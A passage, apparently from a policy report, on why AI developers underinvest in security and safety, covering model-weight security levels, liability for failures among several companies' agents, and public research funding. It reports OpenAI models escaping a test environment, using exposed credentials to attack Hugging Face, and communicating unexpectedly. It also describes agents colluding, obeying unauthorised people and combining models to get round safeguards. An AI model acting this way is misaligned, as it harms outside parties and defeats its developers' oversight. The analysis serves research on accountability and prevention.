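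Under the draft, a developer would keep its most important models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit in inner enclaves, each in a single building, where only tested and approved code could run. A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would make theft slow even if other defences failed. For example, copying two terabytes of weights over a link that carries one megabit a second would take about six months.

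The buildings would follow many of the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold secrets. The chips would keep the model encrypted everywhere except inside the chip. Staff with more access would be investigated more closely, and two people would have to approve any critical operation on the weights. The developer would also inspect components for tampering and screen outside data before letting it in. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for this, or whether anyone can reliably spot data that a skilled adversary has doctored.

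### OpenAI and Anthropic near SL3

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said openly that neither fully meets SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. The exact rating is uncertain because an outsider could miss secret defences or weaknesses known only to staff.

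Anthropic's statements support the main conclusion, though. In August the company said that its safeguards for its most capable models do not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that use previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets that standard. A security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists ten controls that Anthropic uses, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights and a ban on unapproved software. Several resemble measures in the SL5 draft, but Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten.

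Ladish guessed in early 2024 that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. If that guess and the recent reviews are both roughly right, the two leading companies have moved up less than one level in almost three years. That small gain understates their effort, because attackers have also improved. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen people by the time of Ladish's talk.

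Anthropic expects securing its infrastructure against nation-states to get harder. It is adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and AI is helping attackers faster than defenders can adapt. Closing off other ways to copy its models also makes stealing the weights more attractive.

Other developers' plans have been less ambitious. Nevo pointed out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind's published policy called for only SL2 security for some models that could help cause mass casualties. OpenAI's policy at the time named no specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical attacks significantly more likely.

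### How long SL5 would take and what it would cost

Ladish said, citing RAND, that some of the research needed for SL5 might take five years, and guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Nevo, who led the RAND work, estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks nobody is likely to build one without government support. The SL5 Task Force's goal is that by 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The estimates are expert guesses, since nobody has yet protected a frontier model this well.

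The largest cost may be slower research. Under the draft standard, large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might rule out training one model across several distant sites. Engineers would also have to wait for approval before running new code next to the weights. If a developer spends $20 billion a year on research and the rules make it 10% less productive, it loses the equivalent of $2 billion a year, on top of what it pays for buildings and guards. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* mentions that a company also loses valuable computing time when it contains an intrusion.

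SL5 also suits AI used inside a company better than AI that serves customers. A developer can't serve millions of customers from a network with no outside connection, so the copies of the model that serve them would have weaker protection. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, whose best model might be worth more doing research inside the company than answering customers' questions.

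### Where a profit-seeking firm stops

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published the standard model of security spending in 2002. A firm loses *L* if someone breaches its security, and the chance of a breach is *v* if it spends nothing on protection. In one version of the model, spending *z* cuts that chance to

*v* / (α*z* + 1),

where α measures how effective the spending is. The firm wants to minimise its expected loss and its security spending together:

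*vL* / (α*z* + 1) + *z*.

Another dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by α*vL* / (α*z* + 1)². The firm should keep spending until that saving falls to one dollar, which gives

*z* = (√(*v*α*L*) − 1) / α.

Suppose *v* is 0.2 and α is 1 per $1 million, so that the first million dollars halves the chance of theft. Suppose also that if a state stole the weights, the developer would lose $5 billion and society would lose $500 billion. The developer's loss could be $5 billion if its model earns $1 billion a month and rivals will overtake it in five months anyway. With losses in millions of dollars, the developer's best spending is √(0.2 × 5,000) − 1, or about $31 million. Society's is √(0.2 × 500,000) − 1, or about $315 million. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. The table adds a case in which the developer would lose $50 billion.

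| Loss the spender takes into account ($bn) | Best spending ($m) | Chance of theft that remains | Society's remaining expected loss ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 0.63% | 3,162 |
| 50 | 99 | 0.20% | 1,000 |
| 500 | 315 | 0.06% | 316 |

With a security budget of $31 million, another dollar would save the developer $1 but save society $100. Raising the budget to $315 million would cost about $285 million and cut society's expected loss by roughly $2.8 billion.

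Spending rises with the square root of losses, so a hundredfold difference in losses produces only about a tenfold difference in spending. The private incentive is stronger than the losses alone suggest if a firm can buy security a little at a time. SL5 probably can't be bought that way, because a half-built secure facility protects very little. Suppose a facility costs $4 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 2%. It saves the developer an expected 18% of $5 billion, or $0.9 billion a year, so the developer won't build it. It saves society an expected $90 billion a year, and would still be worth building if a theft cost society only about $23 billion.

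In some cases the developer would lose almost nothing. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a flaw in an AI system for use in a future war. The developer's profits stay the same in peacetime, so it has little commercial reason to look for the flaw.

The Gordon and Loeb model also treats each firm separately, but a state that wants a frontier model needs to steal from only one developer. If five developers each have a 1% chance of theft a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 4.9%. If one developer cuts its risk to 0.1%, the total falls only to 4.0%, and it may not fall at all if the thief tries another company. If all five do the same, the total falls to 0.5%. A developer that is alone in spending heavily on security therefore pays for all of it and loses speed, but provides only a small part of the protection that a common standard would.

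### Secure chips and the first secure data centre

Some of the most important protections depend on other companies. Thiergart and colleagues find that today's commercial AI chips don't meet the requirements of SL5. New security features take years to develop, so AI developers have to approach chipmakers while a chip's design can still be changed.

Suppose a chipmaker must spend $600 million to design a secure chip and would earn $200 million from each developer that buys it, so it needs three buyers to break even. Five developers might want the chip, but none wants to place a firm order before knowing its speed and price. The chipmaker can't tell how many would actually buy, and it already has customers who mainly want speed. SecurityWeek reports that AI chips are so scarce that new data centres often accept processors with weaker isolation. A chipmaker that can sell everything it makes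 has even less reason to risk $600 million on a new feature. A guaranteed order would remove that risk, and Kraprayoon proposes that the government provide one through advance purchase commitments for secure clusters.

Free riding is a separate obstacle. The first secure data centre will probably be the most expensive, because its builder pays for mistakes that later builders can avoid. If security adds $3 billion to the cost of the first one and $1 billion to each later one, a developer saves $2 billion by letting a rival go first. Guaranteed orders for chips would not change this incentive to wait, but the developers could share the cost of a prototype.

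The industry is concentrated enough to make progress on both problems. Google designs its own AI chips and could add security features without waiting for anyone else to order them. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes more than 50 participants working on a shared plan, including chip providers, data centre operators and decision-makers from AI developers. A common standard lets a chipmaker design for one set of requirements instead of five, though it doesn't commit anyone to buy the result.

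The US government has begun to write standards as well. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) produced a first draft for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), titled *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. It covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chains and staff to other work. NIST also held a workshop that month, with talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for the whole data centre (NIST, 2026).

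NIST's guidance is voluntary. California's frontier AI law goes a little further by requiring the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of protection. Developers and suppliers can use a voluntary standard to decide what to build, but the standard doesn't make a theft more expensive for the developer. It therefore helps them coordinate much more than it addresses harm to outsiders.

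### How strong the commercial motive is

Developers have good commercial reasons to protect their weights, which are among their most valuable assets and which a thief could use to compete with them. Investors would also value a developer less after a theft. If a developer worth $1 trillion lost 5% of its value, its owners would lose $50 billion, and under the Gordon and Loeb formula the firm would do best to spend $99 million on security. That is still less than a third of the $315 million that would be best for society.

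Government customers can add to the pressure on developers by refusing to buy from those with poor security. But an agency mainly needs the copy it uses to be secure, and that copy may run on the agency's own classified network. A thief can still steal the same weights from a less secure data centre that serves the public.

The dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is the best evidence that developers will invest in stopping rivals from copying them. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), says the companies extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text), which saved them considerable time and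 money. Anthropic has responded by shortening or paraphrasing some of the reasoning its models display, and it trained other models on the altered text to check that it was less useful to copiers. It admits that the defence is "not yet highly robust" against people who deliberately try to get round it.

Distillation also weakens the commercial case for protecting weights. If a rival can get much of a model's ability through ordinary accounts, the developer loses less when someone steals the weights. A state that wants to use the model for weapons or espionage still gains a great deal from stealing them, because they come without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

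Known security failures suggest that companies protect even valuable information unevenly. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had copied files for about a year, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. In April 2026 contractors for Anthropic's data suppliers obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody reached the models' weights.

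Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about break-ins. In 2023 a hacker read messages on an internal OpenAI forum, and the company told its staff but not the public or the FBI. It reportedly believed that the hacker had no connection to a foreign government. That judgement may have been reasonable, but other developers could not learn from the break-in.

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of frontier model weights by a state. This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, since, as Ladish notes, victims never detect most state attacks. In the talk, Ladish predicted that commercial incentives would get developers to SL3, and perhaps some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. The companies' progress fits this prediction fairly well.

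### Who should pay

Governments normally defend companies against foreign states. American federal rules require nuclear plant operators to guard against armed attackers and sabotage, but explicitly excuse them from designing plants to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States. Under a similar division for AI, developers would pay for protection against criminals and ordinary insiders, and the public would pay for much of the rest.

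Some of the work also requires a government. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. They ranked a national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, and better sharing of information about threats and incidents second. Only a government can threaten another state or release classified intelligence. Gekker and colleagues also favour public funding for measures that companies can't justify commercially. Three of them work for Irregular, a security company that could gain business from the recommendations, as they disclose.

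There is a good argument against making taxpayers pay for all the extra security. A developer chooses to build something that states want to steal, and it keeps the profits. If the public pays to protect it, the developer has no reason to consider that cost when deciding how capable a model to build or how many data centres should hold copies. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that developers' security spending doesn't match their own warnings about risk. She thinks they could do much more and that the government should require it.

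Security costs could reasonably be split according to who benefits. Developers could pay for security up to SL3 and for the running costs of security above that level, since those costs rise with the number of copies they keep. The government could pay for research that every developer can use, threat intelligence and a first secure facility. Nevo proposes that the government own the large facilities and run them through public-private partnerships, as it does with the national laboratories.

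Government involvement would not guarantee security. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes suspected Chinese intrusions into several agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. A government that can't always protect its own secrets may not protect a developer's either, and a facility that held several companies' models would be an even more attractive target. The government does have tools that companies lack, such as security clearances and counterintelligence, and these are a better argument for involving it than its security record.

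### Measuring progress

Independent ratings would be the most direct evidence of whether the gap is closing. The reviews reported in December relied on outside information, and the public learned of them from unnamed people. Assessors with full internal access could rate each frontier developer every year and publish the rating without describing the weaknesses. The lowest rating would matter more than the average because a thief needs to steal from only one developer.

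Tests would be better evidence of security than checklists. Nevo wants government teams to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, with permission, using methods that commercial testers can't reproduce. If the teams took longer to get in each year, or failed more often, defences would be improving faster than attacks. The SL5 Task Force's goal suggests another test, in which a developer would try to move one model into a secure facility within six months.

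A chipmaker's announcement of an SL5-ready design with several committed buyers would be much stronger evidence that the coordination problem is easing than another draft standard would be. So would a developer's decision to build a secure facility before automating most of its AI research, especially if no government contract was paying for the facility.

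## Failures among many AI agents and who pays for them

When AI agents from several companies interact and somebody loses money, it may be hard to find any company that did something wrong, whereas a developer whose model has been stolen knows which company failed to protect it. Kraprayoon worries that agents could coordinate out of human sight, amplify small failures into system-wide ones, or combine their abilities to get around safeguards. If nobody can decide who should pay for such failures, no company gains much by preventing them.

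### How sound agents can fail together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies failures among AI agents by the agents' goals. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but act in incompatible ways. They are in conflict when their goals partly differ and they reach an outcome that could have been better for one without being worse for the others. They collude when they cooperate even though people want them to compete.

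Researchers demonstrated miscoordination in simulated driving. They trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on American conventions, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. A separate model described each road scene, and the two copies chose what to do. The copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each trained copy followed its own rules correctly, so a test of either one alone would have found no fault. The models were old and the researchers arranged the clash deliberately, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this would happen on real roads.

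Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent pursues its owner's interests more effectively. Suppose two agents negotiate a supply contract, and each commits to walking away unless it gets most of the gain. The deal collapses and both owners lose, although each agent did what its owner wanted.

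Failures can also spread from agent to agent. Suppose an agent with a wrong price in its records sends it to ten others, and each has an 8% chance of accepting it and passing it on to ten more. Each mistaken agent then misleads 0.8 others on average, and the error dies out after affecting about five agents. If the chance is 12%, each misleads 1.2 others, and the error reaches about 225 agents within 20 rounds and keeps growing. Someone testing a single agent is unlikely to think the difference between 8% and 12% matters much.

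Safeguards can also fail when models are used together. In 2024 Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that a user could split a harmful programming task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. The two models together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

Real deployments are messier than these examples. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and could run commands on a computer. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, believed people who used false identities, and passed bad behaviour on to other agents. Several of these failures are ordinary security faults in individual agents, which a developer could fix without studying groups of agents.

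In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues called multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They attributed this partly to such systems being rare at the time, and partly to problems with single agents that were still unsolved. Both are reasonable grounds for spending little, so the neglect alone is not evidence of under-investment. A company that runs all the agents in a system loses money when they fail, so it has good reason to pay for research that prevents those failures, but this incentive is weakest when the agents belong to different companies.

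### Petrol, rents and the 2010 flash crash

Automated systems caused losses of this kind before there were AI agents. In 2020 the economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations that had probably begun using pricing software around 2017. They inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Profit margins rose by about 9% on average at stations with local competitors, and did not rise at stations without any. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and did not rise if only one did. The increase took about a year to appear, which suggests the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

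Drivers paid more, but it is hard to say that anyone broke the law. European and American competition law generally prohibits agreements to fix prices, and two programs may independently learn to keep prices high without any agreement.

American tenants had an easier target to sue. Many landlords set rents with software from one company, RealPage, that drew on competing landlords' private data. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2024 that pricing algorithms had cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023. In 2025, more than two dozen landlords and property managers agreed to pay over $141 million to settle tenants' claims, less than 4% of that one-year estimate. The tenants could sue because the landlords had signed contracts with a shared supplier, evidence that drivers in Germany lacked.

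In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to the regulators' report, a fund manager had started a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. An automatic five-second pause in trading stopped the fall.

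Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier level. Investors who had sold at less extreme prices had to accept their losses. Regulators took almost five months to explain what had happened, even though the market records every trade. Five years later, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed large orders that day without intending to trade. He eventually forfeited about $12.9 million. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed.

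The crash led to better protection. Regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares within weeks, and in 2012 ordered the industry to build a single record of orders and trades across all exchanges. Trading firms had benefited from having neither, and had not built them on their own.

### Finding out whose agent caused the harm

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent orders medicine from a supplier's sales agent, which books a delivery through a transport company's agent. The medicine arrives spoiled. Four companies may have developed the models and three others deployed them, and a hospital employee gave the original instruction. The sales agent may have described the storage temperature ambiguously, and the transport agent may have made a reasonable guess. Each company recorded only what its own agent did, and some may have deleted their records.

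*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, calls this a "broken attribution chain". Investigators can't reconstruct who was responsible because the organisations share no system for identifying or auditing agents. The framework treats finding the step that produced the outcome as a separate problem. Even with perfect identity records, a court would know who owns the three agents but not which of them went wrong.

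In 2025 Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and asked language models to identify the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive mistake. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. The researchers had complete logs, which a court would rarely have.

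Asking the agents what went wrong helps somewhat if investigators question them separately. In *POIROT* (2026), each agent votes privately on what went wrong, and a program combines the votes. This worked better than asking one outside model. But when the agents saw one another's assessments, they tended to blame the same agent, often wrongly. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about agents' accounts. After agents made decisions in pairs, their statements about how responsible each was for the result had little to do with how much they had adjusted to their partners.

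Tools of this kind may improve quickly, but their makers don't present them as a way to decide who is responsible. *DCFA* (2026), which describes another method of tracing failures, warns against using the method as an automated mechanism for accountability. A company debugging its own product can use a tool that is right half the time, because it can try a fix and see whether the failure goes away, but a court needs better evidence before it orders someone to pay $100 million.

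Victims sometimes can't find out who operates the agent that harmed them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that nobody has a dependable way to link a harmful agent seen on the internet to its operator. It proposes a way to match what the victim observed with the logs of the company that hosts the model. This could help a great deal with agents that run on commercial services, but not with a freely available model running on the operator's own computer, because there is no hosting company to ask.

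### Four firms and a $100 million harm

Suppose four firms' agents work together and have a 30% chance of causing $100 million of harm to outsiders. Each firm can spend $3 million on research and testing that cuts the chance by five percentage points. Each firm's cut is worth $5 million to society, so all four should spend the money.

If a firm can prevent $5 million in damages by spending $3 million, it will do so if it expects to pay all the damages. If it expects to pay only a quarter of them, it won't, because it would save only $1.25 million. It also won't spend the money if no one can be held liable.

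| Who pays for the harm | Firms that act | Chance of harm | Precautions plus expected harm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firm | 0 | 30% | 30 |
| Each firm pays a quarter | 0 | 30% | 30 |
| One firm, known in advance, pays everything | 1 | 25% | 28 |
| Each firm pays the full $100m | 4 | 10% | 22 |
| Only careless firms pay, and courts can identify them | 4 | 10% | 22 |

A firm acts only if it expects to pay more than 60% of the damages, and at most one firm can expect that if the shares add up to 100%. This is an example of what the economist Bengt Holmström called moral hazard in teams. In 1982 he showed that if people can observe only a team's joint result, and the members divide exactly that result among themselves, no division gives every member enough reason to make the right effort.

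Holmström's solution was to let the total payments exceed or fall short of the result. Here, each of the four firms would pay the full $100 million. The victims would get $100 million of the $400 million total, and the government would get the rest. All four firms would then take precautions. But even careful firms would expect to pay $10 million each, or $40 million together, for an expected harm of $10 million. Some might abandon a useful business, and few legislatures would pass such a law.

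Joint and several liability, a common legal rule, lets victims collect the full amount from any one of the responsible firms. This protects victims when some of the firms are bankrupt or have disappeared. But a firm that pays can usually recover the others' shares, so four solvent firms still end up paying a quarter each. The rule has more effect when a large developer works with small companies that couldn't pay. The developer then expects to pay nearly everything, which gives it a strong reason to make the whole system safer.

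The negligence rule in the last row of the table is more encouraging. If three firms have taken precautions, the chance of harm is 15%, and a careless fourth firm would expect to pay $15 million in damages to save $3 million on precautions. It will take precautions as long as the chance that a court will identify it as the careless firm is above 20%. Courts only need to work out which firm skipped a precaution it should have taken. That is often much easier to prove than how much each agent contributed, provided somebody has established what reasonable precautions are. Hardly anyone has done this for interacting agents, and it is part of the research that firms may be neglecting.

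### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does more than most laws to help victims prove their claims. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Courts must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, they presume the defect caused it. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

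Two other provisions are relevant to interacting agents. Courts deciding whether a product is defective consider the foreseeable effects of other products it will connect to, so a developer may have to anticipate how its agent will behave among other companies' agents. Companies liable for the same damage are also jointly and severally liable, meaning that the injured person can claim full compensation from any one of them.

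But the directive gives the victim nothing if a court finds that none of the products was defective. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, property damage or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. A company whose systems an agent had attacked could not claim, nor could a driver who had overpaid for petrol.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have filled part of this gap. It would have helped companies as well as individuals sue over careless use of AI, by making evidence easier to obtain and by presuming in some cases that the carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claims still depend on each country's ordinary law.

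The United States has no general federal law on AI liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over AI tools used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals, if the developers published enough about how the tools work. Congress has not passed either bill.

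Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The company can still dispute causation or argue that somebody else was at fault, so it can blame another company's agent. A second California law that took effect at the same time restricts the use of shared pricing algorithms and makes it easier to bring price-fixing claims.

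Courts have mostly dealt with cases in which everyone knew whose system was involved. In the Air Canada case, a tribunal made the airline pay for its chatbot's false promise. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to sue Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. That decision means that software suppliers in a supply chain can't always leave their customers to answer for the results. In March 2026 another federal judge ordered the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of password-protected Amazon accounts, though an appeals court temporarily suspended the order. None of these decisions divided responsibility among several companies' agents, and no other ruling seems to have done so yet.

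### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known incident involving AI agents took place in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards switched off (OpenAI, 2026). The models searched for the answers to the test and found them on Hugging Face's systems. They also used four accounts on other services, whose login details had been left exposed.

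Hugging Face suffered most of the known harm to outsiders. Its security team and AI agents stopped the attack and had begun reconstructing it when OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI then paid for outside investigators, accepted stricter controls that slowed its research, and gave Hugging Face access to its cybersecurity programme.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. The company wrote in July that its own security team had noticed the unusual activity. In its complaint, California says that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The difference matters for attribution. Hugging Face had announced an attack by an AI agent before OpenAI publicly confirmed that its models were responsible. That confirmation depended on OpenAI's records and its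 willingness to share them, so a less cooperative operator might have stayed unknown.

According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. OpenAI's technical report describes them unexpectedly communicating with one another. Two different models were involved, though one carried out most of the attack. In that sense the attack was a multi-agent failure, and research on how agents behave in groups might have helped prevent it.

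In deciding who pays, however, the incident should be treated as one developer's failure. OpenAI built the models, set up the test and switched off the safeguards. It says in its technical report that the system-level protections used in its products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. Flaws in other companies' software also helped the agents, but OpenAI's main responsibility is clear without comparing the conduct of several agents' owners. The incident is therefore much better evidence that developers can take too little care in testing than that harm among many agents goes uncompensated because nobody can trace it.

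Payment has been slow even when the culprit is known. In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Lotz (2026) reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group relies on California's computer-crime law and the state's new rule about autonomous AI. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

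California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing, and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. It wants a court order, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. The fines would total about $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, if each loss of control counted as one violation, but $2.5 billion if a million Californians were misled and each counted as one. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

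Hugging Face brought neither of these suits. It works with OpenAI, and its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for collaborating. A victim that values its relationship with the developer may prefer not to claim damages, which weakens the developer's incentive to prevent the next attack. Public authorities can make up for this, and several tried. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes 15 states that demanded information, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August.

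In September the European Commission was already looking into an earlier incident, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). In October its AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had entered three organisations' systems during tests. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

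On December 6 the European Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could begin in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers accidents during testing. If they are right, the Act does not cover the kind of activity that has caused the most serious agent incidents so far.

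### Contracts and identity records

There is a good case that new liability law is unnecessary. Courts already hold companies responsible for the tools they use, and have long divided responsibility for pile-ups among drivers, carmakers and parts makers. Firms whose agents deal with each other regularly can also agree in advance who will pay for which losses.

Payment cards show how well this can work. From October 2015, the card networks in the United States, without any legislation, made whichever party had not adopted chip technology pay for fraud with counterfeit cards. The shop paid if it had no chip reader, and the bank paid if it had issued a card without a chip. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by more than three-quarters at shops that had upgraded. The rule resembles the last row of the four-firm table, since liability depends only on who skipped a known precaution.

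Companies are building similar records for AI agents. In 2025 Google announced a payments protocol in which users digitally sign a statement of what their agent may buy, and Visa introduced a way for shops to recognise approved agents. A shop that refuses unidentified agents protects itself and gives operators a reason to register theirs. Such records would at least let the hospital in the earlier example prove what it had ordered.

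Contracts give much less protection to people who never signed one. The card networks could impose their rule because every shop and bank already belonged to them, and fraud cost the members money. No network includes everyone whose agents might meet on the open internet. A contract between petrol stations also wouldn't protect drivers from high prices, because the stations gain from those prices. Contracts and records therefore look adequate for most losses among businesses that trade with each other, but not for losses that fall on outsiders.

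### The cost of leaving agents unchecked

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think the problem will grow even if attribution improves. They argue that the cost of getting an agent to do a task is falling quickly, while the cost of checking its work is falling much more slowly because checking takes human time, so companies will increasingly deploy agents whose work nobody has verified. The companies keep the savings while the rest of society bears much of the risk. They call this a "Trojan Horse" externality.

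Suppose an agent does a job worth $50 and has a 1% chance of making an error that causes $5,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $50. A human check costs $20 and catches 80% of errors. The job brings society a net gain of $20 with the check and nothing without it. But if the company pays for only a quarter of the harm, the check saves it $10 and costs $20, so it skips the check. Over a million jobs, the unchecked agents would do $50 million of harm, of which other people would bear $37.5 million.

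The company would check if it had to pay for more than half of the harm or, without any change in the law, if checking cost less than $10. Catalini and colleagues' prediction therefore depends heavily on whether checking stays expensive. They warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the checker may miss the same errors as the agent. *POIROT*'s agents, which talked one another into blaming the wrong culprit, are a small example. But many tasks, such as writing software that must pass a set of tests, don't need a person to look at every result. Catalini and colleagues offer a theory rather than a measurement, and it is most convincing for work whose errors take a long time to show.

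They call on governments to treat the means of verification as a public good and to make companies liable for rare disasters. A shared method of tracing agents would make it easier to sue the right company, and companies that expect such suits would have more reason to adopt the method.

### A test with planted faults

Researchers could measure how serious the attribution problem is without waiting for a disaster. Several companies could run their agents together in a simulated market, while an organiser secretly removed a standard precaution from some of them. When something went wrong, investigators would try to identify the careless company using only the records that companies normally keep. If they were right most of the time, ordinary negligence law could probably give companies enough reason to take care. In the four-firm example, identifying a careless firm one time in five would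 be enough. If investigators did no better after the companies had adopted identity records and shared logs, the case for public research on attribution would be much stronger.

Incident reports would show how often attribution is unclear. The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each involved a single developer, and if nearly all serious incidents are similar, unclear attribution is a minor reason for under-investment. But a count of reported incidents would be too low, because it would miss those that nobody can trace to an AI agent. Investigators would also need to check the records of a random sample of unexplained losses, such as those from sudden price movements and network failures, for agent activity.

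## Whether public money would close the gap

Government could pay for the safety research that companies leave undone, but this would help only if the money went to useful work that companies or charities would not otherwise have funded. Kraprayoon's memo proposes several ways to spend the money, and governments have begun to try some of them.

### The memo's remedies

Kraprayoon's main proposal is a research consortium led by two federal agencies: DARPA, which funds high-risk military research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, they would get early access to results, shared rights, and government-funded researchers working on "their deployment challenges". Companies could use the results commercially, and the government could use them for any government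 purpose.

The consortium would give university researchers the access to frontier models that they now lack. But companies already have good reason to pay for work on their deployment problems, because solving them wins customers. If the companies choose the projects, taxpayers could pay for the research that markets supply best.

Fast grants are for early, speculative work. NSF staff can already award two kinds without the usual outside review, with limits of roughly $200,000 and $300,000. The memo cites a finding that more than 10% of projects under an earlier NSF scheme produced transformative results, but this is hard to interpret without the rate for ordinary grants. The larger grant would pay for about two training runs of the school-mathematics model described earlier, at $140,000 each, so it suits research on small models.

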